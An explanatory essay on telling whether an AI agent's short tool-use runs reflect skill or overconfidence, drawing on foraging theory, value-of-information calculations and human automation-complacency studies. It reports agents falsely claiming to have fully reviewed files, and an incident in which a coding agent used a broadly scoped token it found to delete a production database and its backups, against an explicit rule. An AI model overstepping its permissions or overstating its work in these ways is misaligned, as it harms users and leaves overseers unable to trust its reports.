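# When an AI agent's efficiency signals overconfidence instead of competence

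## What a low call count can mean

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools, such as those for searching the web, opening files, running commands and changing documents. Each use of a tool is a *call*. The model requests a call, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing its next step. All the calls and results on one task make up a *run* (research papers usually say "trajectory").

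Some agents make far fewer calls than others for the same task. Fewer calls save time and money, and a low count can be a sign of ability. But an agent can also keep the count low by skipping the step that would have shown it was wrong. Anyone who relies on the agent's work needs evidence other than the count to tell which happened.

### How an agent works through a task

Anthropic divides the work of its coding agent, Claude Code, into three phases that overlap and repeat: gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. In a worked example for developers, Anthropic describes an agent that fixes failing tests in login code with five calls. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures, opens the code file and the test file, edits the code, and runs the tests again. This time all three pass. The agent then writes a short message reporting the fix, and the run ends because the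 message contains no call.

An agent's run continues until the model writes a response without requesting a tool call, unless it first reaches a developer's cap on steps or spending. Nothing in this loop forces the agent to verify its work. An agent that edits the code and announces a fix without testing it ends its run the same way as one that reran the tests.

A *check* is a call an agent makes to find out whether something it believes or has produced is correct. An agent checks when it reads a file before editing it, runs the tests afterwards, or opens a source before citing it. Whether a call is a check depends on why the agent makes it. Opening a file is a check when the agent does so to confirm a belief, but not when it is only looking for the line it has already decided to change.

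*TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, collected the logs of 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in their daily work. The agents made 10.8 calls per request on average, but the median was 2, and the busiest tenth of requests took 30 or more. A run of four calls is well below the mean but twice the median, so whether it is short depends on the task.

### Two agents, four calls each

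Suppose a web service cuts off file uploads after 30 seconds, and its owner wants to allow 120. Two agents get the job. (The example is invented.)

| Call | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the configuration file, which has no line for the time limit | The same |
| 2 | Opens the program file that loads the settings, and finds the accepted names and default values | Opens the error log, and finds that uploads stop at 30 seconds |
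| 3 | Adds a line with the name it found and the value 120 | Adds a line with the name `upload_timeout` and the value 120 |
| 4 | Restarts the service, which starts without an error | The same |

Both agents report that uploads can now take up to 120 seconds. The first inferred the setting's name from a file it had read, while the second assumed it. The assumed name, `upload_timeout`, is plausible, and if it is right, the two agents leave identical configuration files. If the real name is `upload_timeout_seconds` and the service ignores names it doesn't recognise, the limit stays at 30 seconds and nobody sees an error. The restart succeeds whether or not the name is right, so it cannot expose the mistake.

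*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested ways of applying edits to code and found that silent failures of this kind can be common. Edits that located their target by function name changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time. Edits that located it by line number corrupted 99.1% of files when the file had shifted by a single line. Formats that quote the text to be replaced tended to fail with a visible error instead.

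A fifth call, a one-minute test upload, would have caught the second agent's error. The first agent skipped that upload too. It has good evidence for the name, but it hasn't ruled out a separate 30-second limit elsewhere in the system.

### Grounding, calibration and overconfidence

*Grounding* is support for a claim or action from evidence the agent obtained during the run, rather than from memory or assumption. Suppose both agents finish with the same three claims: uploads used to stop at 30 seconds, a setting with a certain name controls this limit, and uploads can now take 120 seconds. The first agent read both the default limit and the setting's name, so two of its three claims are grounded. The second agent has evidence only for the old limit, so only one of its claims is grounded, even if its guess was right and all three claims are correct.

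*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual success. Take fifty tasks on which an agent puts its chance of success at 80%. If it succeeds on 40 of them, its confidence was right. If it succeeds on 30, its real rate is 60% and it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, *overconfidence* being confidence higher than the actual rate of success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) extends the definition to an agent in the middle of a run. At each step *t*, the stated confidence *c* should satisfy

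c_t ≈ P(Y = 1 | h_t),

where *Y* = 1 means that the whole run ends in success and *h* is everything that has happened so far. The target is eventual success because several different next steps may all be reasonable, which leaves no clear sense in which a single step is "correct".

In practice, the gap between predicted and actual success can be much wider than 20 points. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time.

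An agent can be calibrated without being grounded. If it guesses setting names without looking anything up, but reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, and its user at least knows how likely a guess is to be right.

An agent's closing message is a poor guide to how much it looked at. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough to fit in each model's working context. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though seeing a single line counted as reading the file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects planted in the files at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file. An observer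 therefore has to check the log of calls and results, which Claude Code and Codex save by default, to see what the agent based its conclusions on.

### Five explanations of a short run

A run may be short, or both short and successful, because the agent was skilled, lucky or overconfident, because it had doubts but did not act on them, or because someone made it use fewer calls. More than one of these can be true at once. Luck, for instance, explains why a run succeeded but not why the agent stopped when it did.

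A skilled agent makes few calls because the ones it makes settle the question. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) describes an agent that plans to test three hypotheses about a bug, finds the cause with the first test, and drops the other two. Skill can also be very general. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games.

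The log of a skilled short run usually contains a result that supports each important decision, such as the result of the first agent's second call. That result may be missing if the model already knew the answer. If the service is popular, the second agent may know the name, and its log will look the same as if it had guessed. To find out, one has to ask the same model for the name repeatedly, without tools. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a test of this kind on arithmetic and factual questions. It counted a tool as unnecessary for a given model and question only if the model answered correctly without it in all ten runs.

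Many runs make it easier to tell luck from competence. If the second agent's guesses are right 70% of the time, it will still fix five different services in a row about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), but ten in a row only about 3% of the time. The services have to differ because the model may well make the same guess every time on the same service, in which case a string of successes would prove little.

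Human players get lucky too. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, used to score each level against the second-best human player. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that it switched to the median player so that one unusually efficient run would no longer set the standard. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found cases where an earlier model beat a level without having learned the game. A later level that depends on the same rule is a natural test of whether the model learned it.

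A short run reflects overconfidence if the agent skipped a check because it wrongly thought the check was unnecessary. The log alone can't establish this, because an agent that is sure and an agent that is guessing may make the same calls. Establishing it requires comparing the agent's confidence estimates with its success rate over many tasks. It also matters when the agent is asked for an estimate. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which also found stated confidence consistently above the success rate, suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. If so, the time to ask the second agent about the name is before the edit.

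An agent may also fail to call a tool when its internal activity indicates that it needs one. Cheng and colleagues sorted questions by whether each of four models needed help, then offered the models a calculator or a search tool. On 39% of the arithmetic questions, the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, needed the calculator but did not call it. The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed the tool. In the two models they traced question by question, most of the wrong decisions occurred when the probe correctly predicted whether the tool was needed but the model did the opposite. Letting the probe force or block the call cut one model's wrong decisions on arithmetic from 41.6% to 9.4%.

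This is decent evidence that the models had the information and didn't use it. It is weaker evidence of anything like doubt, because a probe on arithmetic could be detecting how long and complicated the sum is. Cheng and colleagues found a fainter signal on factual questions, where the wording gives little clue to the difficulty. The models were also small, and the tasks were single questions. In an ordinary log, the nearest visible sign is a sentence such as "the setting is probably called `upload_timeout`", followed directly by the edit.

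Finally, someone may have set the agent up to make fewer calls. A cap on steps or spending leaves a distinct error in the record when the agent hits it, but with other limits the run looks as if it finished normally. Claude models have an effort setting, and at lower effort they make fewer and terser calls. Anthropic's *Effort* warns that in long agent prompts, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely at low effort to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. Prompts can also reduce calls. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* offers developers a line asking for the fewest useful rounds of tool use, as long as correctness comes first.

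Users don't always know that such a limit applies. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium to reduce long waits, and most users kept the new default. By mid-March, the number of files read per edit in one customer's logs had fallen from 6.6 to 2.0, VibeCodeHQ reported. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 after complaints, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A penalty on calls during training would be even harder to spot because it wouldn't appear in the prompt or the settings.

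Overconfidence, ignored doubt and imposed limits can all produce exactly the calls in the second agent's log. A confidence estimate taken before the edit helps to separate the first two, because an overconfident agent gives a high figure that its record doesn't support, while an agent that ignores its doubt gives a low one and edits anyway. A second run without the limits helps to identify the third. If the agent now opens the program file, the limits are the likely reason it didn't before. Hallie similarly advises users to raise the effort if Claude skipped a file or didn't run the tests, and to pick a more capable model if it had the context and clearly tried.

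The rerun is an imperfect test, though. According to Hallie, effort governs how certain the model needs to be before it treats a task as done, so raising effort could add checks to an overconfident run as well. When the two measurements disagree, the confidence estimate deserves more weight.

### Why a long run is no clearer

A high call count can mean careful work or wasted work. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models on school mathematics problems with optional tools. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, made unnecessary calls on more than half of the problems, and in some cases using a tool led the model to a wrong answer when it would have been right without one. Those models are now old, but the tendency persists. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* notes that GPT-6 Astra may test small changes more broadly than necessary, and provides a prompt to limit this.

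A fault in the surrounding software can also cause extra calls. For about two weeks in the spring of 2026, a bug in Claude Code deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for over an hour. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had acted, and users noticed repetition and odd tool choices, which Anthropic traced to the bug.

An agent can also run irrelevant checks or ignore the results of relevant ones. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) grades verification from 0, for independent and targeted checks that change what the agent does, to 5, for no checks. Checking unrelated to the main risk scores 3, and "ceremonial" checking scores 4. A separate scale covers agents that keep their first preference regardless of the evidence. Restarting the upload service six times would lengthen the second agent's run without giving it any information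 about the name. A third agent could run the right check, the one-minute test upload, see it fail at 30 seconds, and report success anyway. That check would be its fifth call, one more than either of the other agents made.

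## How much checking a task deserves

A run is too short if the agent left out a call that was worth making. Both agents skipped a test upload that would have taken a minute and might have saved somebody an hour of puzzling over failed uploads. Judging that omission means weighing the minute against the possible hour. Research on how animals and people search explains when to stop looking for new information, and decision theory explains when to check an existing belief.

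### Searching as foraging

Information foraging theory models how people look for information the way biologists model how animals look for food. Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, built it from three models. The patch model covers how long to stay in one place, since information tends to come in clusters. The scent model covers the cues, such as a link's wording or a file's name, that a searcher uses to guess what the link or file contains. The diet model covers which kinds of information to pursue.

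All three assume that the searcher is trying to get the most valuable information per unit of cost. If *U* is the value gained, *Ts* the time spent searching and *Th* the time spent using what the search turned up, the quantity to maximise is

R = U / (Ts + Th).

*Information Farming* (Azzopardi and Roegiest, 2026) cites studies in which the theory explained how people browse the web, reword their queries and search professionally. The theory also applies fairly easily to an AI agent. A patch is a file, an error log or a page of search results, and searching it uses up time, money or room in the model's working context.

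### When to leave a patch

The biologist Eric Charnov published the rule for when to leave, the *marginal value theorem*, in 1976. A forager gains the most over the long run if it leaves each patch when its current rate of gain there falls to its average rate across the whole environment, including travel time. It loses by staying longer because it could gain more elsewhere, and by leaving sooner because it starts another journey while the patch still yields more than average.

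Take a patch that gives

g(t) = 10(1 − e^(−t/5))

units of information in *t* minutes. The first minute gives 1.8 units and the tenth gives 0.3, and no stay, however long, gives more than 10. If it takes *T* minutes to reach each new patch, the average rate is g(t) / (T + t). That average is highest where the slope of *g* equals it, which for this patch means

e^(t/5) − 1 − t/5 = T/5.

The best stay is about 5.7 minutes when travel takes 5 minutes, and about 2.9 minutes when travel takes 1 minute.

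| Length of stay (minutes) | Units gained | Units per minute, travel time 5 | Units per minute, travel time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| 2.9 | 4.4 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 5.7 | 6.8 | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

So a stay of 2.9 minutes is ideal in one environment and too short in the other. Where travel takes 5 minutes, leaving after 2.9 minutes instead of 5.7 lowers the forager's long-run rate by only about 12%.

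The order in which information appears matters too. *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) applied the theorem to Scatter/Gather, a program that sorted a large collection of documents into clusters for the user to choose from. Within a cluster, relevant and irrelevant titles came in random order, so the hundredth title was as likely to be useful as the first. Because the rate of gain never fell, a reader who had found a cluster worth opening had no reason to stop halfway down. The model predicted that if the program listed the titles most likely to be relevant first, users would find relevant documents faster and leave each cluster sooner. Similarly, when an agent reads only the top three results of a web search, whether it is right to stop there depends on how well the search engine ranked the results.

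The theorem requires the forager to know the average rate for an environment it may have only just entered. Eliassen (2009) raises this difficulty for animals and concludes that they need either learning or inborn expectations. An agent opening an unfamiliar codebase has what it has seen so far in the run, plus expectations from its training. If those expectations come mostly from tidy, conventional projects, the agent may well stop checking too early in a messy one.

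### Why an expert's search is short

Good scent shortens a search mainly by helping the searcher avoid useless files. Suppose two programmers each need 20 units of information, useful files yield it at the rate given above, and opening any file takes a minute. The expert can tell from the names which files are useful. The novice opens four useless files for every useful one, so reaching each useful file takes the novice five minutes and the expert one. If both follow the theorem, the expert opens about five files and finishes in about 18 minutes, while the novice opens about fifteen and takes about 31 minutes.

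The expert's log is a third as long as the novice's, and the expert missed nothing. The first agent in the upload example searched like the expert when it went straight to the program file that loads the settings.

But scent is a prediction, and it can be wrong. In *Revisiting Human Information Foraging*, Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour (2024) stress that foragers act on the value and cost they expect, and forage efficiently only when these match the actual ones. Henley, who has studied programmers as foragers, defines the best choice as the one with the highest v/c, where *v* is value and *c* is cost. The choice a person makes is the one with the highest E(v)/E(c), where *E* marks an estimate.

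Programmers get plenty of practice at such estimates but still often get them wrong. In *The whats and hows of programmers' foraging diets* (Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues, 2013), nine professional developers spent half of their debugging time foraging for information. *Foraging and navigations, fundamentally* (Piorkowski, Henley and colleagues, 2016) compared what developers expected from each place they went to in the code with what they got. More than half of the moves produced less value than the developer had predicted, and nearly 40% took more effort.

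Part of that shortfall would appear even if developers' estimates were right on average, because someone who always picks the most promising option will tend to pick options that look better than they are. Expecting too much from looking also leads people to look too often, while the main concern here is checking too little. Still, the finding shows that experienced people are poor at predicting how much they will gain by looking. It can't show how often they wrongly passed over a file, because a developer who never opens a file never learns what was in it, just as an agent that skips a check never learns what it would have found.

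The instructions also matter. *To fix or to learn?* (Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues, 2015) reports a study in which eleven people worked on a bug. About half had to fix it, and the others had to learn enough to help someone else fix it. The two groups looked for different kinds of information in different kinds of places, and different tactics worked for each group. Eleven people are too few to show how large the effect usually is. Still, most coding agents are told to fix the bug, and a user who wants the agent to understand the code before changing it may have to ask for that.

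### What foraging theory leaves out

Suppose the second agent had opened the program file and found that `upload_timeout` was the right name. It would have made the same edit, and the call would have added nothing to a count of new finds.

An agent that strictly followed the simplest form of foraging theory would never run a test it expected its code to pass. In the Scatter/Gather work, Pirolli and Card measured value by the number of relevant documents a person collected. Their diet model ranks kinds of information by gain per minute of handling, and includes a kind only if it does at least as well as the average of the kinds ranked above it. The forager should ignore everything else, however often it turns up. Their example is junk mail. A check that the agent expects to pass would probably add almost no new information, so the model would exclude it too.

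The value of a check depends on what the agent could reasonably believe before it saw the result. The reason to run a test is the small chance that it fails, so a passing result doesn't show that the test was a waste, just as a year without a fire doesn't show that fire insurance was a waste.

Pirolli and Card wrote that the value of information depends on the larger task it serves, rather than residing in a document, and may be a better outcome for that task. They counted documents in their experiment for convenience. Decision theory has a measure that fits the broader idea. The *value of information* is how much better a decision can be expected to turn out if the person making it learns something first.

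### The value of a check

For a single check, four quantities are enough:

- *p* is the chance that the agent is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that the check reveals the error, if there is one.
- *L* is the loss if the error goes through.
- *c* is the cost of the check.

Without the check, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the agent pays *c* for certain and still suffers the loss when it is wrong and the check misses the error, which comes to c + p(1 − d)L. The check is worth making when the second figure is smaller than the first, that is, when

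p × d × L > c.

Dividing by d × L gives the *break-even error rate*, the chance of being wrong above which the check pays for itself:

p* = c / (d × L).

Suppose reading a file before editing it takes 0.2 minutes and would reveal 90% of the relevant errors, and an error that gets through takes 60 minutes to find and repair. The break-even error rate is then 0.2 / (0.9 × 60), or about 0.37%. An agent that is wrong more than about once in 270 such edits should read the file first.

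Suppose two agents both estimate their chance of error at 0.2% and therefore skip the reading, which saves each of them 200 minutes over 1,000 edits. The first agent's estimate is correct, and it makes two errors. Checking would have caught 1.8 of them on average and saved 108 minutes, so skipping leaves the agent 92 minutes ahead. The second agent actually errs 2% of the time and makes 20 errors. Checking would have caught 18 of these and saved 1,080 minutes, so skipping leaves the agent 880 minutes behind.

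On any one edit, the logs of the two agents are identical. Both go straight to the edit, with the same belief and for the same reason. The outcomes are usually identical too, because the overconfident agent gets 98% of its edits right, which gives it better than a one-in-three chance of making fifty in a row without a mistake. Going straight to the edit is enough work for the first agent and too little for the second because their real error rates differ, and neither log contains those rates.

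The formula also applies to the upload example. The test upload takes a minute and would almost certainly expose a limit that was still at 30 seconds. With an hour at stake, the test is worth running if the chance of error is above about 1.7%. If the second agent guesses setting names correctly 70% of the time, its chance of error is 30%, and the one-minute test saves an expected 18 minutes. For the first agent, the remaining risk is a separate limit elsewhere. If the chance of that is 2%, the test saves an expected 1.2 minutes, and skipping it is a close call. For the restart, *d* is zero, so it is worth nothing as a check on the setting name.

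### When to stop checking

A check that passes makes an error less likely, which lowers the value of the next one. After one pass, the chance that the agent is still wrong is

p′ = p(1 − d) / (1 − p × d).

The agent that errs 2% of the time should check once and stop, because a check that finds no error lowers its chance of being wrong to 0.20%, below the break-even rate of 0.37%. For an agent that starts with a 30% chance of being wrong, that chance falls to 4.1% after one such check, 0.43% after two and 0.04% after three. It should make three checks, since the chance is still above break-even after two. The value of the information from each further check falls, much as a forager's returns from a patch do, until the expected benefit no longer justifies another check.

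The calculation assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching what the earlier ones missed. Running the same test three times doesn't meet this assumption, because an error that the test can't detect will be missed every time. Reading the program file, testing an upload and then looking in the error log come much closer, since one check could easily catch a mistake that another misses.

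False alarms make checks less worthwhile. If 1% of correct edits trigger a spurious test failure that takes 20 minutes to investigate, the average time spent on the 0.2-minute check roughly doubles, and so does the break-even error rate. If an error takes time to fix even when the agent catches it early, the check saves only the difference in time between an early repair and a late one, and that difference should replace *L*.

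In practice, the hardest part is that the agent has to estimate both the loss and its own chance of error. Because the formula multiplies the two, an agent that underestimates the loss tenfold will skip as many checks as one that underestimates its error rate tenfold. An agent can therefore be perfectly calibrated about whether it is right and still check too little if it doesn't understand what depends on the answer. The cost and the loss may also fall on different people. For example, the company that runs the agent may pay for the extra call, while the customer loses the hour.

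### Losses that nobody can undo

Irreversible actions deserve more checking because the loss is often larger and nothing that happens afterwards can reduce it. A test, a reviewer or a user may still catch a bad edit to a program, and someone can then restore the old version. A test run after a permanent deletion can only confirm that the data is gone, so all useful checking has to happen before the deletion.

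Suppose the 0.2-minute check could prevent a mistake that would take 100 hours to fix, instead of one. The break-even error rate falls by a factor of 100, to about 0.0037%, or one in 27,000. Nobody could establish that an agent is that reliable without watching it make the same kind of decision tens of thousands of times. So in practice, an agent should make a quick check before an irreversible action, however sure it is. A business that the loss would bankrupt should be even more cautious, because the formula is based on average losses over many tasks, and a bankrupt business has no later tasks to average over.

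In April 2026, an agent skipped such a check at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a post on X. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, for ABC News, that the agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the production database that paying customers were using. The deletion took about nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

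Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a delete command for the production volume. The token covered everything in the account, the widest permission Railway offers. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'* adds that PocketOS had created the token for routine work and did not realise that it gave access to production.

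When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it said it had guessed, without verifying, that the deletion would affect only staging. According to eWeek, it also said it had neither checked whether the volume's identifier was shared across environments nor read Railway's documentation.

The explanation fits the facts, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent was confident when it sent the command. A model asked to account for a disaster will write something plausible, and "I guessed" is plausible whether the agent was sure, was in doubt or never considered the question. A check was clearly missing, but the agent may or may not have been overconfident.

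According to Farrant (2026), in the Euronews report *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Rental businesses temporarily lost access to customer records and bookings. Suppose that looking up which environments used the volume would have taken two minutes and had a 90% chance of exposing the mistake. If the only loss were 30 hours of one person's time, the check would be worth making whenever the chance of a mistake was above 0.12%. Railway kept separate disaster backups off-site, and its chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after getting in touch with Crane, who had feared a far greater loss because he believed three months of reservations were gone for good. But as far as the published accounts show, the agent had no evidence of those backups when it acted, so the recovery doesn't make its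 decision any better.

The PocketOS agent's instructions forbade destructive or irreversible commands without the user's explicit approval, and the agent acknowledged breaking that rule in its reply to Crane, Farrant reports. The rule makes sense because, at very low break-even rates, an agent's estimate of its own reliability is of no use, and it is better to ask every time. But a written instruction can't block a command, and Railway didn't block this one either. Railway gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to reverse the decision, but it carried out the same command immediately when a program sent it. A user who knew only the website could easily have greatly underestimated the possible loss.

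Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, as Abdelwahab explains. The delay reduces how careful agents need to be. If someone can notice and reverse a mistaken deletion in ten minutes, the break-even error rate for the same two-minute check rises from 0.12% to about 22%. An agent that is 90% sure could then reasonably go ahead without checking, as long as somebody notices any mistake within the 48 hours.

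Many systems have no such delay, including the ordinary commands for deleting files on a personal computer. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a newer Claude model that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. Listing the directory's contents first would have taken one call.

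## How studies of people separate expertise from neglect

You can't tell from a log alone whether a skipped check was a mistake. Psychologists had the same problem decades ago when studying pilots and control-room operators. An operator who seldom looks at an instrument may know that it changes slowly, or may have stopped paying attention, and an observer who only counts glances can't tell which.

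### Looking rarely and looking too rarely

*Automation complacency* is the usual name for supervising an automatic system too little. In an influential experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of the faults it missed, while those whose system varied in reliability caught about 82%. The researchers concluded that constant reliability had made people complacent.

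Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, objected that a missed fault doesn't reveal how often the person looked. Even someone who divides attention perfectly among several instruments is looking away from each one most of the time. Suppose the best schedule for monitoring a control panel allows one look at a warning light every five seconds, and the light stays on for two seconds. An operator who follows that schedule exactly will miss the light 60% of the time. To call this operator complacent, they wrote, is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the system's design may be at fault (quoted in *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance).

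To show that a person was complacent, a researcher needs to know how often the person looked and how often they should have looked. Moray (2003) calls people complacent if they look less often than the optimal schedule requires, sceptical if they look more often, and *eutactic*, from the Greek for "well ordered", if they keep to the schedule.

John Senders, who began studying how people watch instruments in the 1950s, had already worked out a way to calculate such a schedule. If a needle swings no faster than *W* cycles per second, an observer can reconstruct its whole movement from 2*W* looks per second. The observer therefore needs 12 looks a minute for a needle limited to 0.1 cycles per second, and 60 for one limited to 0.5. An operator who looks at each 20 times a minute checks the slow needle more often than necessary and the fast one only a third as often as necessary.

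Senders found that people looked more often at faster dials, though the difference was smaller than his theory predicted. Later eye-tracking work showed that a dial's position and how much it catches the eye also affect how often people look at it. According to TU Delft's lecture slides *Cyber Ergonomics Sampling Behavior*, Moray found in 1986 that experienced observers respond more to the statistics of the signals they watch. A veteran may therefore look at a slow dial less often than a beginner does because the veteran has learned that it is slow.

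The definition in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), which summarises the common ground among researchers, only partly follows Moray's standard. It requires monitoring below an optimal or normative rate, but also requires that the shortfall lead to a failure, which makes the label depend on luck. If two operators each neglected the same dial for an hour and it moved for only one of them, only that operator would count as complacent.

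Changing the standard for optimal monitoring can also reverse a conclusion about whether operators are complacent. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* scored how efficiently operators in a flight simulation divided their attention, using data from earlier research. Operators with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

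### Scoring checks against what the decision needed

Senders's approach suits dials that move constantly, but an agent's checks are more like those of a person deciding whether to verify a recommendation. A research group in Berlin built an experiment around that decision.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, put 24 people in charge of a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system ran by itself until something broke, such as a valve or a sensor. A computer aid then raised the alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could accept the diagnosis or first verify it by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent history. Each reading stayed visible for only ten seconds, so the researchers had a record of everything participants looked at. Participants also had two small side tasks, which gave them a reason to hurry.

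The researchers worked out which readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis. They scored checking as the share of those readings that the participant opened before ordering the repair, from 0 for no verification to 1 for complete verification. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that two to four readings were enough for most diagnoses in a later version of the simulator. If a diagnosis needed three readings, a participant who opened all three would score 1, while one who opened only ten others would score 0.

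All participants knew that the aid could fail, but only half had seen it give wrong diagnoses during training. In the test, the aid worked properly for some time and then gave a wrong diagnosis, which five of the 24 participants (21%) followed. These five tended to be the people who had verified least, although some others who verified too little avoided the error. Participants who had seen the aid fail in training verified significantly more than those who had only heard that it might.

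*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a companion experiment with 23 engineering students. It used the same kind of simulator, but the aid's failures in training were missed alarms instead of wrong diagnoses. The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

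| | Had met missed alarms in training | Had only been warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while all seemed well | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm in time | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm in time | 18% | 22% |

The warned group caught up after one bad experience, but the extra care didn't extend to the aid's other function, diagnosis. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of all participants accepted the wrong one. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by the same research group, people who encountered wrong diagnoses in training later verified diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system any more closely when the aid was silent.

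The most useful result for judging agents concerns the nine faults that the aid diagnosed correctly. On those faults, participants who would later catch the wrong diagnosis opened 89% of the necessary readings on average, while those who would later accept it opened 49%. The two groups already differed in how much they checked, but a record of outcomes would not have shown this because all nine diagnoses were right.

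Both experiments were small, each ended with a single wrong diagnosis, and most of the evidence comes from students with a few hours' practice. The score also measures participants against complete verification, regardless of the effort required. That standard is fair insofar as the experimenters had told participants to cross-check. But stopping at 60% was a poor choice only if the aid's failure rate was above the break-even error rate.

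### Looking without seeing

Bahner and colleagues noticed that about a fifth of the people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to refute it. To investigate such cases, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), stopped the simulation immediately after the decision and asked participants what they had seen.

Of 88 students, 11 followed the aid's wrong advice. Six of them had not checked every relevant reading. The other five had, but four of them showed little or no awareness of what the readings said. The remaining student had apparently seen that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Eleven errors are too few to establish how common each kind is, but they do show that a person can check every relevant reading without taking in the evidence.

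Half of these students had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and only 4.5% of them accepted a later wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others. Among those who worked with the aid longest, the early failure raised the share of necessary readings they opened from 92.0% to 97.4%. It did not significantly change how long they took to decide, so decision time alone would not have revealed the improvement.

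Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant difference in error rate between people who had seen five correct diagnoses in a row and people who had seen twenty. Trust rose with each run of correct diagnoses, but a single failure changed it much more.

Radiologists also miss tumours they have looked at. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody (1978) tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for small tumours. The radiologists never looked at or near about 30% of the tumours they missed, and they glanced at another 25% too briefly to recognise them. They looked at the remaining 45% long enough to recognise them, so they had probably noticed something and dismissed it. More looking would have helped with the tumours they never looked at, but it might not have helped with those they dismissed.

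Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats failing to monitor automation and accepting its bad advice as related effects of where people direct their attention. It reports that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. It also concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from following faulty aids. The Berlin experiments fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". Experiencing a failure in training lowered the rate of neglect, sometimes by a lot, but some people in every experiment still checked too little.

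### Experts who look less

Expertise, as well as neglect, can lead people to look less. *Expertise differences in the comprehension of visualizations* (Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö, 2011) pooled 296 results from eye-tracking studies in medicine, sport, transport and other fields, covering 819 experts and 893 novices. The experts generally performed better. Their fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) were shorter, and they reached the relevant parts of an image sooner.

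But experts made fewer fixations only on irrelevant areas, and they made more on relevant ones. A total count combines the two, so an expert's total could be lower, higher, or the same. To recognise expertise in an eye-tracking record, a researcher has to decide in advance which parts of the image matter, just as the Berlin group had to list the readings that each diagnosis required.

Kundel, Nodine and colleagues (2007) found that observers reading mammograms looked at 57% of the cancers within the first second, which is too little time to search an X-ray inch by inch. They proposed that experts take in the whole image at once, notice that something looks abnormal, and move their eyes straight to it, while beginners scan until they come across something. Experts then scan the image to confirm their first impression and look for anything they missed.

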